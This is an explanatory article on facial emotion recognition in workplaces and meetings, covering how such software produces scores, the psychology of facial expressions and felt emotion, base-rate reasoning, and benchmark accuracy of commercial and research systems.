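# Facial Emotion Recognition at Work and in Meetings: Accuracy and Bias

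## What does facial emotion recognition measure, and where is it used at work?

Facial emotion recognition is software that assigns emotion labels or scores to a face in an image or video. A typical system takes a webcam picture and returns a score for each of several emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The psychologist Paul Ekman held that these six emotions are common to all people. Many products still build on his theory, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance*, although other researchers have disputed it for decades. The software belongs to a wider field, affective computing, which also covers systems that work from voices and text.

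In 2005, a facial emotion recognition program rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). A painting has no mood, so the figures measure something other than mood.

### From a video frame to a set of probabilities

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free research toolkit that processes an image, such as one frame of a video call, in stages. A detector finds the faces in the frame and returns a box around each, with a confidence score. The software then aligns each face so that the eyes and mouth sit roughly where the later stages need them. Next, a landmark network locates fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips, 68 or 98 of them depending on the training set. For each point it computes a heatmap, a grid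 of probabilities for where the point lies, which it converts into one pair of coordinates. Another network condenses the whole face into a long list of numbers describing its appearance, and the software joins this list to the landmarks.

The joined list feeds separate modules for gaze, action units and emotion. An action unit is a numbered facial muscle movement in the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in the late 1970s. Action unit 4 lowers the brow, action unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips and action unit 26 drops the jaw. The codes describe only movement. To produce training data, trained coders watch video and record which units are active. In some datasets, they also rate how strong each movement is on a six-point scale. This work is slow and expensive, so coded video is scarce.

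The emotion module takes the same list of numbers as the action-unit module and does not use that module's results. OpenFace 3.0 therefore labels a face angry because the whole face resembles training faces labelled "anger", not because the system has detected a lowered brow. Other systems skip landmarks and action units altogether. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network built at Microsoft that directly classifies a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels.

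The last layer of such a network produces one raw score per emotion, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Raw scores of 2 for happiness, 1 for neutral and 0 for anger become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, just as the Mona Lisa's percentages add up to 100. "83% happy" therefore means that happiness received 83% of a fixed total divided among the software's labels, not that the person is very happy. Even a face that fits none of the labels gets percentages that add up to 100.

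OpenFace 3.0 takes 38 milliseconds per frame without a graphics processor, or about 26 frames a second. At that rate, an hour-long meeting produces more than 90,000 sets of scores for each participant, which a product has to reduce to a word or a chart.

### Where the labels come from

This kind of network learns from labeled faces. Some datasets contain posed photographs, where a photographer asks someone to look angry, for example, and that instruction becomes the label. Others contain pictures from the internet that raters label by eye.

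FER+ is a widely used example of the rated kind. Its predecessor, FER, came from a web search for faces using emotion-related keywords, and its labels were about 65% accurate, give or take five points. Barsoum and colleagues had crowd workers relabel the images, typically for one or two US cents per label. Each worker chose from Ekman's six emotions, neutral and contempt. The team first stopped as soon as two workers agreed on an image, but found the quality unsatisfactory and went up to ten workers per image. The majority label from three workers matched the majority label from all ten on 46% of images. The match rose to about 67% with five workers and above 80% with seven.

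Each FER+ image has a spread of votes, such as six for neutral, three for sadness and one for anger. Barsoum and colleagues found that networks trained on the whole spread did over one percentage point better than networks trained on the winning label alone, which suggests that the disagreement holds information. For testing, though, they used the winning label as the ground truth, the answer that a system's output is checked against. Researchers sometimes remove the most puzzling faces before they start. *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022) excluded every FER+ image whose most popular label was "unknown" or "not a face", but images from a camera in a meeting aren't filtered this way.

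The FER+ raters saw only the face, in a greyscale image of 48 by 48 pixels, and nobody asked the people in the images how they felt.

### Three claims behind one score

Suppose the software returns "anger, 0.8" for an employee who is frowning at a spreadsheet. Someone who reads that score may take it to mean any of the following:

- **A muscle moved.** Action unit 4 lowered the brow. A trained coder can check this by looking at the frame.
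- **Observers would call the face angry.** This is a claim about an expression label, the word that raters or software attach to how a face looks. A panel of raters can check it.
- **The employee is angry.** This is a claim about felt emotion, what the person is experiencing. The usual check is to ask them.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If the employee is frowning in concentration, the brow is lowered and most observers might well say "angry", yet the employee is not angry. A network trained on FER+ has learned to predict expression labels, and a high score on that dataset is evidence only of how well it does so. Inferring felt emotion from the labels requires assuming that people who look angry to strangers generally are angry. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, rejects the idea behind this assumption, telling The Atlantic that facial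 movements "don't have inherent emotional meaning".

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses a test set of 2,500 portraits produced by image generators, each rated by four psychology experts for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The people in the portraits do not exist and so feel nothing, and Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record only what observers perceive. The experts did not always agree, and for one portrait their ratings of "relief" were 7, 0, 0 and 3. When the emotion labels are this fine, there may be no settled answer even about how a face looks.

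Some uses require only that the software detect an expression. Northeastern Global News reports that in 2020 a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when an employee smiled. Such a door works if it detects the smile, regardless of how the employee feels. But a manager who reads a chart of the team's happiness is relying on the software to infer what people feel.

### The same task from a prompt

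Vision-language models are now an alternative to dedicated networks. They are general AI models that take images and text and answer in text. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a systematic review, explains that these models connect an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into numbers, and the language model processes those numbers together with the words of the prompt. The user does not need to train anything on labelled faces.

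Prompts vary a good deal. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) told 20 models to act as experts in facial expression and gave them the full list of permitted labels. *Reading Smiles* (2025) also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about eyebrow position, eye openness and visible teeth, and had it score valence (how positive or negative the expression is) and arousal (how intense it is). *Chehre* (2026) uses video and asks newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, for the two labels that best describe the visible expression, with "None" as an option.

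To collect the answer, researchers can either read the text that the language model writes or use the probability it computes for each possible next word. Hallmen and colleagues asked "Does this face express X?" once for each of the 40 emotions and recorded the probability of "yes". These probabilities need not add up to 1, so a face can score high on several emotions or on none.

The choice of procedure can decide the result. Hallmen and colleagues re-scored published answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the five emotions where the experts agreed most, using an agreement scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.00 under a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions for every face. It scored 0.43 under a different prompt without that requirement, close to the 0.47 agreement between two experts. An employer's prompt is therefore part of the measurement, and two employers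 using the same model with different prompts may get very different results.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Accuracy is the share of images on which the software's top label matches the ground truth. Chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, is 12.5% with eight labels and 14.3% with seven. A confusion matrix shows which labels the software confuses, with a row for each true label and a column for each label the software gave. The matrix below comes from Barsoum and colleagues' best network. Its counts are the smallest whole numbers that fit their published percentages. "Other four" pools happiness, surprise, sadness and fear, so its last cell includes some mix-ups among those four.

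| Raters' majority label | Software: neutral | Software: anger | Software: disgust | Software: contempt | Software: other four | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,039 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1,151 |
| Anger | 31 | 251 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 305 |
| Disgust | 2 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Contempt | 13 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| Other four | 150 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 1,652 | 1,836 |

The network correctly classified 2,849 of 3,335 images across all eight labels, an accuracy of 85%. It did well on neutral and happy faces, which make up more than three-fifths of the images, but badly on the rare labels. Of the 19 faces that raters called disgusted, it labelled 5 correctly and 11 as angry. It correctly labelled one of the 24 faces they called contemptuous.

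The F1 score reveals this sort of weakness. It combines recall, the share of true cases that the software finds, with precision, the share of cases given a label that actually belong to it. For disgust, recall is 5 out of 19, or 26%, and precision is 5 out of 10, or 50%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.34. Averaged over the eight labels, the network's F1 is 0.65, well below 85%.

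In a more extreme case, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o reached 34.6% accuracy on FER+ test images, with an average F1 of 6.6%. They found that the model tended to answer "neutral" when an image was blurry. Its accuracy was nearly three times chance level, but a program that always answered "neutral" would do about as well, because roughly 35% of the images are neutral.

For an employer, the column for anger may matter more than any of these summaries. The network labelled 312 faces angry, and raters had called 61 of them, about one in five, something else. That proportion depends on how common angry faces are in a given setting (the base rate). They make up 9% of this test set. If they were 1% of the faces in an office, and the network's error rates stayed the same, about seven in ten of its "anger" labels would be wrong, in the sense that raters would have chosen another word.

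### What employers use, and what exists only on paper

Many vendors sell tools that promise to detect emotion at work. *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), an article in the magazine Interactions by Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan, draws on studies of 229 vendors that sell such tools for employment and of 86 patent applications. But "emotion AI" in this sense includes tools that analyze voices and text, and several of the best-known workplace examples don't use a camera.

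Video meetings provide the clearest example. MorphCast analyses participants' emotions in real time and has a Zoom extension, according to the newsletter Tech Brew. Ellen Cushing of The Atlantic ran it on her own face during a meeting with her boss. It described her as generally "amused", "determined" and "interested" and occasionally "impatient", according to The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*. Software of this type works the same way on a video sales call. Some workplaces also use webcams to judge whether employees are attentive from their eye movements, body shifts and facial expressions, according to *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis of a workplace surveillance bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis does not name any of the employers.

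The Californian start-up Imentiv AI offers to read emotions from job candidates' facial expressions and tone of voice, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). This shows that the product is on sale, but not how many employers have bought it.

Call centres mostly analyse sound. The labour federation that sponsored the California bill told the committee that MetLife and Humana had used Verint software to monitor whether agents sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received reports on which agents got the most prompts. The Decoder reports that Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot called "Patty" that rates how friendly employees are to customers. Evidence about the accuracy of face analysis can't be used to judge whether these systems are accurate.

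Driver monitoring uses the face to look for signs of fatigue or lost concentration, which are not emotions in Ekman's sense. Haulage firms fit trucks with cameras that run Visage Technologies software for this purpose, according to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The firms justify the cameras on safety grounds.

Patents are weaker evidence of workplace use than headlines about them suggest, because companies never commercialise most of them. The Irish Times reports that Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, while filings by Amazon and Nvidia concern voice or audio, and one by Meta covers a wearable device that records the wearer's voice and surroundings. Only Microsoft's involves reading faces in a meeting. Microsoft researchers also built AffectiveSpotlight, an experimental system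 that chose which listeners' faces a presenter saw, but it remained a research prototype. WeWork, the office-rental company, built a prototype that tracked moods in its co-working spaces by camera and microphone. It gave high scores even for uncomfortable smiles, and the plan went no further.

Microsoft has also withdrawn an emotion recognition product. In November 2015 it released a test version of a service that let developers add emotion detection to their apps, with the same eight labels as FER+. *Microsoft Helps Developers Build Emotion Detection into Apps* (Schwartz, 2015) lists the company's proposed uses, including gauging shoppers' reactions to a store display. Amazon and Google also came to sell emotion analysis through their cloud services, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. An article on longform.social reports that in June 2022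 Microsoft announced it would retire emotion recognition from Azure Face, its face-analysis service, along with the inference of gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. Developers can still put the same eight labels into a prompt for a general vision-language model, as Zhang and colleagues did with models from OpenAI and Google.

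## Does a facial expression show what a person feels?

A facial expression shows what a person feels to some extent. People smile more often when they are happy, and scowl more often when they are angry, than chance would predict, and few researchers dispute this. They disagree about how strong the connection is and how often the same expressions appear for other reasons. Both limit what facial emotion recognition can do, because even software that labelled every expression correctly could reveal felt emotion only as well as the face does.

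### Six emotions and their predicted faces

Psychologists call Ekman's theory the basic-emotion view. It holds that each of a few emotions has a prototype, a typical pattern of facial movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains that the theory allows for some variation, such as a missing or extra movement, and attributes larger departures to something other than the emotion. For example, a person may deliberately suppress a scowl or follow a "display rule", a social norm about which feelings to show. The theory still holds that a core pattern remains and that an observer can use it to diagnose the emotion.

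Charles Darwin proposed these pairings of face and emotion in 1872, drawing on earlier photographs and anatomical drawings. Barrett and colleagues note that he stipulated the pairings rather than discovered them. Ekman later looked for evidence among the Fore of the remote highlands of Papua New Guinea. In work he published in 1972, researchers read Fore people a short emotional story and asked each to show how his face would look if he were the person in it. Then 34 American college students watched videotapes of nine of them and picked one of six emotion words for each pose, so blind guessing would be right 17% of the time.

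| Emotion | Predicted movements (action units) | Students who chose the intended word |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Cheeks raised, lip corners pulled up (6, 12) | 73% |
| Sadness | Inner brows raised and drawn together, lip corners down (1, 4, 15, with 11 or 17) | 68% |
| Anger | Brows lowered, eyes wide, lids and lips tight (4, 5, 7, 23) | 51% |
| Disgust | Upper lip raised (10) | 46% |
| Surprise | Brows and upper lids raised, jaw dropped (1, 2, 5, 26) | 27% |
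| Fear | Upper lids raised, with brows raised or lips stretched (1, 2, 5 or 5, 20) | 18% |

The students did better than chance on the first four emotions but not on surprise or fear. So the Fore and the Americans seem to have shared some ideas about what an angry or a happy face looks like. But the Fore participants were posing, so the experiment could not show what their faces did when they were actually angry.

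Much of the later research has the same gap. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, report that two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience from 2000 to 2020 used photographs from only four sources. Most of these photographs show posed expressions. For some, the photographer told people which muscles to move (wrinkle the nose, part the lips) without mentioning disgust. Viewers who answer "disgust" are therefore labelling the expression, and there is no felt emotion to check their answer against. According to *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, there is also little evidence that people who make the faces labelled "anger" go on to behave angrily.

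Testing the theory directly requires observing people's faces while they feel an emotion. Rosenberg and Ekman reported the first evidence of this kind in 1994. They showed people emotional films and had them report their feelings moment by moment. There are now enough such studies to estimate how often the predicted expressions appear.

### How often does the predicted face appear?

Barrett and her four co-authors came from different theoretical traditions. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, which published the review. They set out four conditions that a facial pattern must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it: reliability, specificity, generalizability and validity.

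Reliability is how often people make a particular face when they feel a particular emotion, such as how often they scowl when they are angry. The review counts 70% or more as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak. These thresholds come from earlier work by several researchers, including Ekman and Dacher Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who defends the idea of universal expressions, so they were not invented to make the basic-emotion view fail.

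The review rated reliability as weak for spontaneous expressions, both in the laboratory and in everyday settings. In two field studies, for example, researchers looked for the Duchenne smile in judo fighters who had just won a match. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the lip corners and is reputed to be the sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy he said he was.

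*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) provides the most direct numbers, from three meta-analyses of studies of the six emotions. In the one limited to studies that used the Facial Action Coding System to look for the complete predicted expression, that expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time on average. Including partial expressions and other ways of measuring the face raised the figure to 23%.

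They also tested whether stronger feelings go with stronger expressions. The average correlation was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, so differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the differences in expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Barrett and colleagues describe a 2018 version of the same project, which covered 76 studies and 4,487 people. Its averages were almost the same, at 0.22 and 0.31, and the share of episodes with the predicted face ranged from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion.

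A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from these data. It points out that the association is about one and a half times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in social and personality psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some studies out of their main analyses, such as those that compared the same person's face across different emotions, and those of amusement, which they did not count as happiness. The reply argues that including these studies would make the association even larger.

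The reply is right that the association is real and, by the standards of psychology, fairly large. A correlation of 0.30 can support a theory of emotion by showing that feelings and faces are related on average, but it is too weak for a manager to judge from one employee's face whether that person is angry now. The point about comparing people with themselves may matter more in practice, because software could also compare each face with that person's usual expression.

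Posed faces fit the theory much better than spontaneous ones. Barrett and colleagues compare the spontaneous results with two studies in which students from seven countries posed the expressions they thought they made. The poses for anger, fear and surprise matched the predictions with moderate to strong reliability. One explanation is that people pose what they believe about emotions, and these beliefs are more consistent than their behaviour. If so, software trained on posed photographs learns those beliefs.

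### The same scowl for different reasons

Even if a facial expression accompanies an emotion fairly often, it is poor evidence of that emotion if it is also common at other times. A scowl is specific to anger only if people rarely scowl when they are sad, confused or concentrating. Barrett and colleagues rated the specificity of spontaneous expressions as "unknown" because most studies did not report how often the predicted expression appeared without the predicted emotion.

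Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, measured something close to it. They took 604 photographs of professional actors from two published books. The photographer had given each actor a detailed situation to play, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. The study then proceeded in steps:

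1. 839 people read the scenarios without seeing the photographs, about 30 each, and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions. The researchers assigned each scenario to the emotion with the highest median rating.
2. Three trained coders recorded which action units each actor had used. The team had wanted to use software for this, but its certified coders found that the software systematically miscoded some movements.
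3. The researchers compared each pose with the predicted face for its scenario's emotion, using a match score: twice the number of shared action units, divided by the total number in both faces.

If the predicted angry face uses action units 4, 5, 7 and 23, and an actor uses 4, 7, 25 and 26, they share two units. The score is twice the number of shared units divided by the sum of the units in each face, or 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. The median score was 0.50 for happiness and 0.44 for both fear and surprise, all in the moderate range. Awe scored 0.63, but it had only two scenarios. The other nine emotions, including anger, which had 128 scenarios, scored below 0.4.

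Specificity was no better. Of the poses that resembled the predicted angry face, 48% went with scenarios that readers had linked to other emotions. That was the lowest rate among the nine emotions the team could test, and the average was 58%. The average rose to 77% when the team kept only the 444 most intense scenarios, perhaps because intense situations tend to evoke several emotions at once.

The researchers then asked new groups to rate the photographs, either alone or together with the scenario. Ratings of the two together correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenario alone (median correlation 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (0.66), so people who knew the situation relied heavily on it. Anger was a partial exception, the only emotion for which the scenario did not contribute more than the face.

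The actors in this study were performing, which weakens it as evidence about feelings. It also used still photographs, which lose any information in the movement. But actors make a living by portraying emotion convincingly, and these actors did not all make the same face to show anger.

A scowl is ambiguous partly because people use their faces to converse as well as to express emotion. *Facial clues to conversational intentions*, a 2025 review by Judith Holler, reports that people make about 100 facial movements a minute when they talk, and many of these need not express any emotion. Speakers of English, French and Dutch often furrow their brows when they ask a question, especially to clear something up, so a colleague who does this in a budget meeting may just want to hear a figure again. Dutch speakers tend to raise their brows with "huh?" and furrow them with a narrower request such as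 "who?". Furrowed brows can also signal doubt or disagreement, and they appear both when people are concentrating and when they are aggressive.

Generalizability, the review's third condition, requires the same results across different studies and groups of people. The review found little evidence of this. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events, and expressions also vary between better-studied cultures. Studies of babies showed how easily researchers can read an emotion into a face. In a 1983 experiment, babies scowled when an adult took a cookie away, and the researchers called the scowls anger. Years later, some of the same researchers concluded that such movements accompany distress in general.

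Validity requires independent evidence that the person was in the emotional state. Almost no study addresses validity, because there is no objective test for an emotion. When people are angry, for example, the electrical conductance of their skin may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore mostly ask people how they feel, but people can be mistaken or unable to put a feeling into words. Errors in self-reports usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true correlation between face and feeling may be somewhat stronger than 0.30. The lack of an objective test also means that an employer can't easily check whether the software is right.

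Barrett and colleagues conclude that people make the predicted faces for these six emotions more often than chance, but not reliably and specifically enough to diagnose anyone's emotional state from their face. Some readers of the review suggest a broader conclusion.

### The case that faces are informative

*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study in support of universal expressions. Earlier research had relied on surveys and small samples. Cowen and Keltner examined whether everyday situations, such as weddings and sporting competitions, go with particular expressions in different cultures. Doing this by hand would have meant watching millions of hours of footage (Google Research, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*, 2021), so they used a neural network to analyze about 6 million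 YouTube clips from 144 countries (Technology Networks, *The 16 facial expressions most commonly shared around the world*).

Each of the 16 expressions was associated with its own pattern of situations, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world. In the university's announcement, Keltner said the result "supports Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in our faces is universal among humans".

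This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random and that people in different places use them in similar ways. It goes well beyond posed photographs and fills part of the gap in generalizability that the 2019 review found. The 70% figure measures how similar the regions were to one another, not how often a given expression reveals a given emotion. The analysis linked expressions to situations and had no reports of how people felt, so it can't show whether a smiling wedding guest is happy, polite or bored.

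Barrett objects to the labels, which this network, like those trained on FER+, learned from human raters. If the raters shared a stereotype about what triumph looks like, the network would find that stereotype all over the world. The regional similarities would remain, since something visible in the faces must still vary with the situation, but the study can't show that the labels name what people felt.

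In a 2017 paper that Barrett and colleagues quote, Keltner and a co-author wrote that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. A defender of facial expressions can still argue that they carry probabilistic information, so that a scowl makes it more likely that someone is angry but doesn't prove it. Barrett and colleagues don't deny this, and they say explicitly that facial movements are not meaningless. The two camps are therefore closer on the facts than their papers' titles suggest, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how much an expression changes the probability of an emotion.

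Nikolic, Kret and colleagues (2026) take a similar middle position in *How and Why Emotions are Expressed*, which introduces a collection of new research on how people produce expressions. They hold that emotions and their outward signs are linked consistently enough to give observers important information. They also summarise a review of 49 neuroscience articles, which concludes that feeling and expression are partly separable and that brain systems for self-control affect which feelings reach the face. In the same collection, Ralph Adolphs, a co-author of Barrett's 2019 review, goes further and proposes that expressions are largely independent of conscious feeling. A face might then reflect an emotional state that the person does not consciously feel. That would make self-reports a worse way to check what a face shows, but it would not support a company's claim to know how its staff feel.

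Dawel and colleagues describe some of the physical basis for the separation between feeling and expression. The face has two control systems, one involuntary and one voluntary, and brain damage can disable either of them. Some patients can smile on request but do not smile at a pleasant event, while others show the reverse. In most people the two systems work together, so a facial expression usually reflects both feeling and intention. Dawel and colleagues call the relationship between emotion and expression "weak and variable".

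### From a scowl to the probability of anger

Reliability runs from feeling to face: if someone is angry, how likely is a scowl? Software has to go the other way, from the scowl to the anger, and Barrett and colleagues call this a reverse inference. The two probabilities can be very different. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(anger given scowl) = P(scowl given anger) × P(anger) ÷ P(scowl)

Take a hypothetical employee who is angry in 10% of moments, and who scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, the employee scowls in 30 of the 100 angry ones and 90 of the other 900. The employee is therefore angry in only 30 of the 120 scowling moments, or 25%.

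A scowl still raises the probability of anger from 10% to 25%. But a manager who assumed anger at every scowl would be wrong three times out of four and would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments. The absence of a scowl lowers the probability of anger only from 10% to 8%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of moments when the employee is angry. Only the base rate varies in the next table.

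| Moments in which the employee is angry | Angry scowls per 1,000 moments | Other scowls per 1,000 moments | Chance that a scowl means anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| 10% | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 25% | 75 | 75 | 50% |
| 50% | 150 | 50 | 75% |

The same scowl is therefore much better evidence of anger in a heated dispute than in a routine status meeting. For the same reason, results from a study full of emotional material do not carry over to an office. About a fifth of the scenarios in the actors' photographs were angry, which is probably far more anger than people encounter in an ordinary working day.

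A scowl would be a better sign of anger if the employee rarely scowled at other times than if they scowled more often when angry. If they scowled in 70% of angry moments, which Barrett and colleagues would count as strong reliability, a scowl would still mean anger only 44% of the time. If they scowled in the original 30% of angry moments but in only 2% of other moments, the figure would rise to 63%. The lack of data on specificity is therefore a serious problem, because studies give a rough idea of how often people scowl when they are angry but a much poorer one of how often they scowl when they are not.

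In the example, scowls are three times as common in angry moments as in others, so by Bayes' rule a scowl triples the odds of anger, from 1:9 to 3:9. Being 90% sure of anger would require odds of 9:1. That is 81 times the starting odds, so the evidence would have to be 81 times as common in angry moments as in others. Four independent clues, each as strong as the scowl, would be enough, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 is 81.

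A camera can collect thousands of clues an hour, but successive video frames are not independent. Someone concentrating on a spreadsheet may keep the same lowered brow for ten minutes, and software that misreads it will make the same mistake in every frame. Other clues, such as what the person has just said or what has just happened in the meeting, are more likely to add new information.

People also differ in how often they scowl, which the example leaves out. Suppose two employees are each angry in 10% of moments. The first scowls in 60% of angry moments and 40% of other moments, so when this person scowls, they are angry 14% of the time. The second scowls in 15% of angry moments and 2% of other moments, so when this person scowls, they are angry 45% of the time. Software that gives both scowls the same score would overstate the first employee's anger.

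## How accurate are the systems on test images and video?

The calculations above are based on the assumption that software can recognise a scowl. Developers publish accuracy figures for this, but nearly all of them measure agreement with expression labels, not with what the person felt.

### What a score of 92% means

Suppose a hypothetical system matches the raters' label on 92 of 100 faces, and the raters' label matches the felt emotion on 50. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to the raters', both identify the felt emotion on 46 faces (0.92 × 50), and the system could identify it by chance on up to 4 that the raters mislabeled. A system that always matched the raters would identify it on 50, so raising the benchmark score from 92% to 100% would improve recognition of felt emotion by at most 4 faces in 100.

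Some test images are also unusually easy. According to *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* (Salas-Cáceres, Lorenzo-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), the makers of WSEFEP, a set of posed photographs, picked 30 people from 120 applicants, partly for their acting experience. They then kept the photographs that independent judges rated purest and most intense. FaceReader 10, a commercial program from Noldus, labels 96% of these photographs correctly, but identifying the emotion a good actor was told to show is very different from reading a colleague's mood.

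In at least one benchmark, Hume-Reaction, the people in the videos themselves rated how strongly they had reacted, in seven categories. The best test result in the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* is an average correlation of 0.53 with those ratings, from a system that uses only the video. That corresponds to only about 28% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation is still higher than the 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found between feelings and the predicted expressions, perhaps because software can pick up any visible cue and not just six prototypes.

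### Eight commercial products in 2020

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, tested eight products on 937 short videos. In 467 of them, people acted out the six basic emotions on instruction. The other 470 showed students watching film and television scenes chosen to provoke emotions. All the videos showed the face from the front, at close range, with a still camera and adequate light. Fourteen people also watched every video and chose one of the six emotions or "no/other emotion".

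The human observers were right 72% of the time and the products 54% on average. Emotient's Facet did best, at 62%. FaceReader 7 scored 57%, Visage Technologies 55% and Microsoft 53%. MorphCast, the company whose software now plugs into Zoom, scored 49%, and CrowdEmotion came last at 48%. These are old versions, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate the same companies' products are today.

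On the posed videos, the two best products were almost as accurate as the human observers. Most products did worse on the spontaneous videos, though still better than chance, and their mistakes on those were less like people's. Dupré and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the products mostly on posed or acted faces, which are more uniform.

In the spontaneous half of the test, the "right" answer was the database authors' own unvalidated judgement of what each student's face showed. This half also had 196 happy clips and only 3 angry ones. A program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42%, and three clips are far too few to judge how well a system detects spontaneous anger.

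Accuracy also depends on the strength of the expression. Dupré and colleagues describe an earlier test in which CERT, a forerunner of Facet, recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions but only 21% of subtle ones. Human observers' accuracy fell only from 88% to 79%. The same product can also score differently on different tests. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, found that FaceReader 7 classified 80% of standardised expressions correctly, compared with 57% on the 937 videos.

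### Specialised models now

Researchers now test mostly on photographs from the web. Two of the main sets are RAF-DB, with about 30,000 images, and AffectNet, with about 404,000 hand-labelled ones. Two networks, S2D (2024) and MHAN (2026), reached 92.57% on RAF-DB, the highest accuracy in the 2026 review. The top five results are within about half a percentage point of one another.

AffectNet is harder. The highest accuracies in the review are 68.4% with seven labels, from the 2025 network QWTR, and 68.5% with eight labels, from a network published in 2020. *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025) reports 74.8% with seven labels and 72.6% with eight. Papers differ in how they train and test, so a gap of a few points between two papers may not mean much.

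When two people labelled the same AffectNet images, they agreed on 60.7% of them. The best networks therefore match the official label about as often as a second person would, or somewhat more often, though the comparison is rough because the images labelled twice are not the test images. Beyond that level, a network may improve its score by learning the habits of one dataset's raters, which would not help people who use it elsewhere.

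An employer's camera produces images from outside any benchmark, so tests that train a model on one dataset and test it on another are more useful. The S2D model reached 92.2% accuracy on RAF-DB after training on RAF-DB, but 76.2% after training on AffectNet. On AffectNet, it reached 66.4% after training on AffectNet, but 47.6% after training on RAF-DB. Such tests are rare. Of the 185 results in the review's main comparison tables, 184 come from training and testing on the same dataset.

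Detecting muscle movements isn't a solved problem either, although it is the most modest of the three claims behind a score. On two standard video sets, the best networks in the review reach average F1 scores of 65% and 63% for detecting action units, the coded facial muscle movements.

Salas-Cáceres and colleagues recently tested 11 systems, including a commercial product and research models, on two sets of posed photographs and two sets of videos in which actors spoke short sentences with a given emotion. The systems included DAN, a specialised network, and FaceLLM, a vision-language model trained on faces.

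| System | WSEFEP (photos) | ADFES (photos) | RAVDESS (video) | CREMA-D (video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceReader 10 | 96.2% | 98.7% | 36.8% | 14.9% |
| DAN, trained on AffectNet | 86.7% | 90.9% | 60.5% | 48.7% |
| FaceLLM | 74.8% | 78.4% | 44.1% | 43.5% |
| Mean of all 11 systems | 73.6% | 74.7% | 45.0% | 36.1% |

All four sets contain acted emotion, so a switch to spontaneous feeling can't explain the fall in accuracy from photographs to video. The actors in the videos were talking and had less intense expressions, as people do in meetings. Noldus reports accuracies of 98.7% and 97.2% in its manual for the same two sets of photographs, so a buyer who reads only the manual would see correct figures for photographs but none for conditions like those in a meeting.

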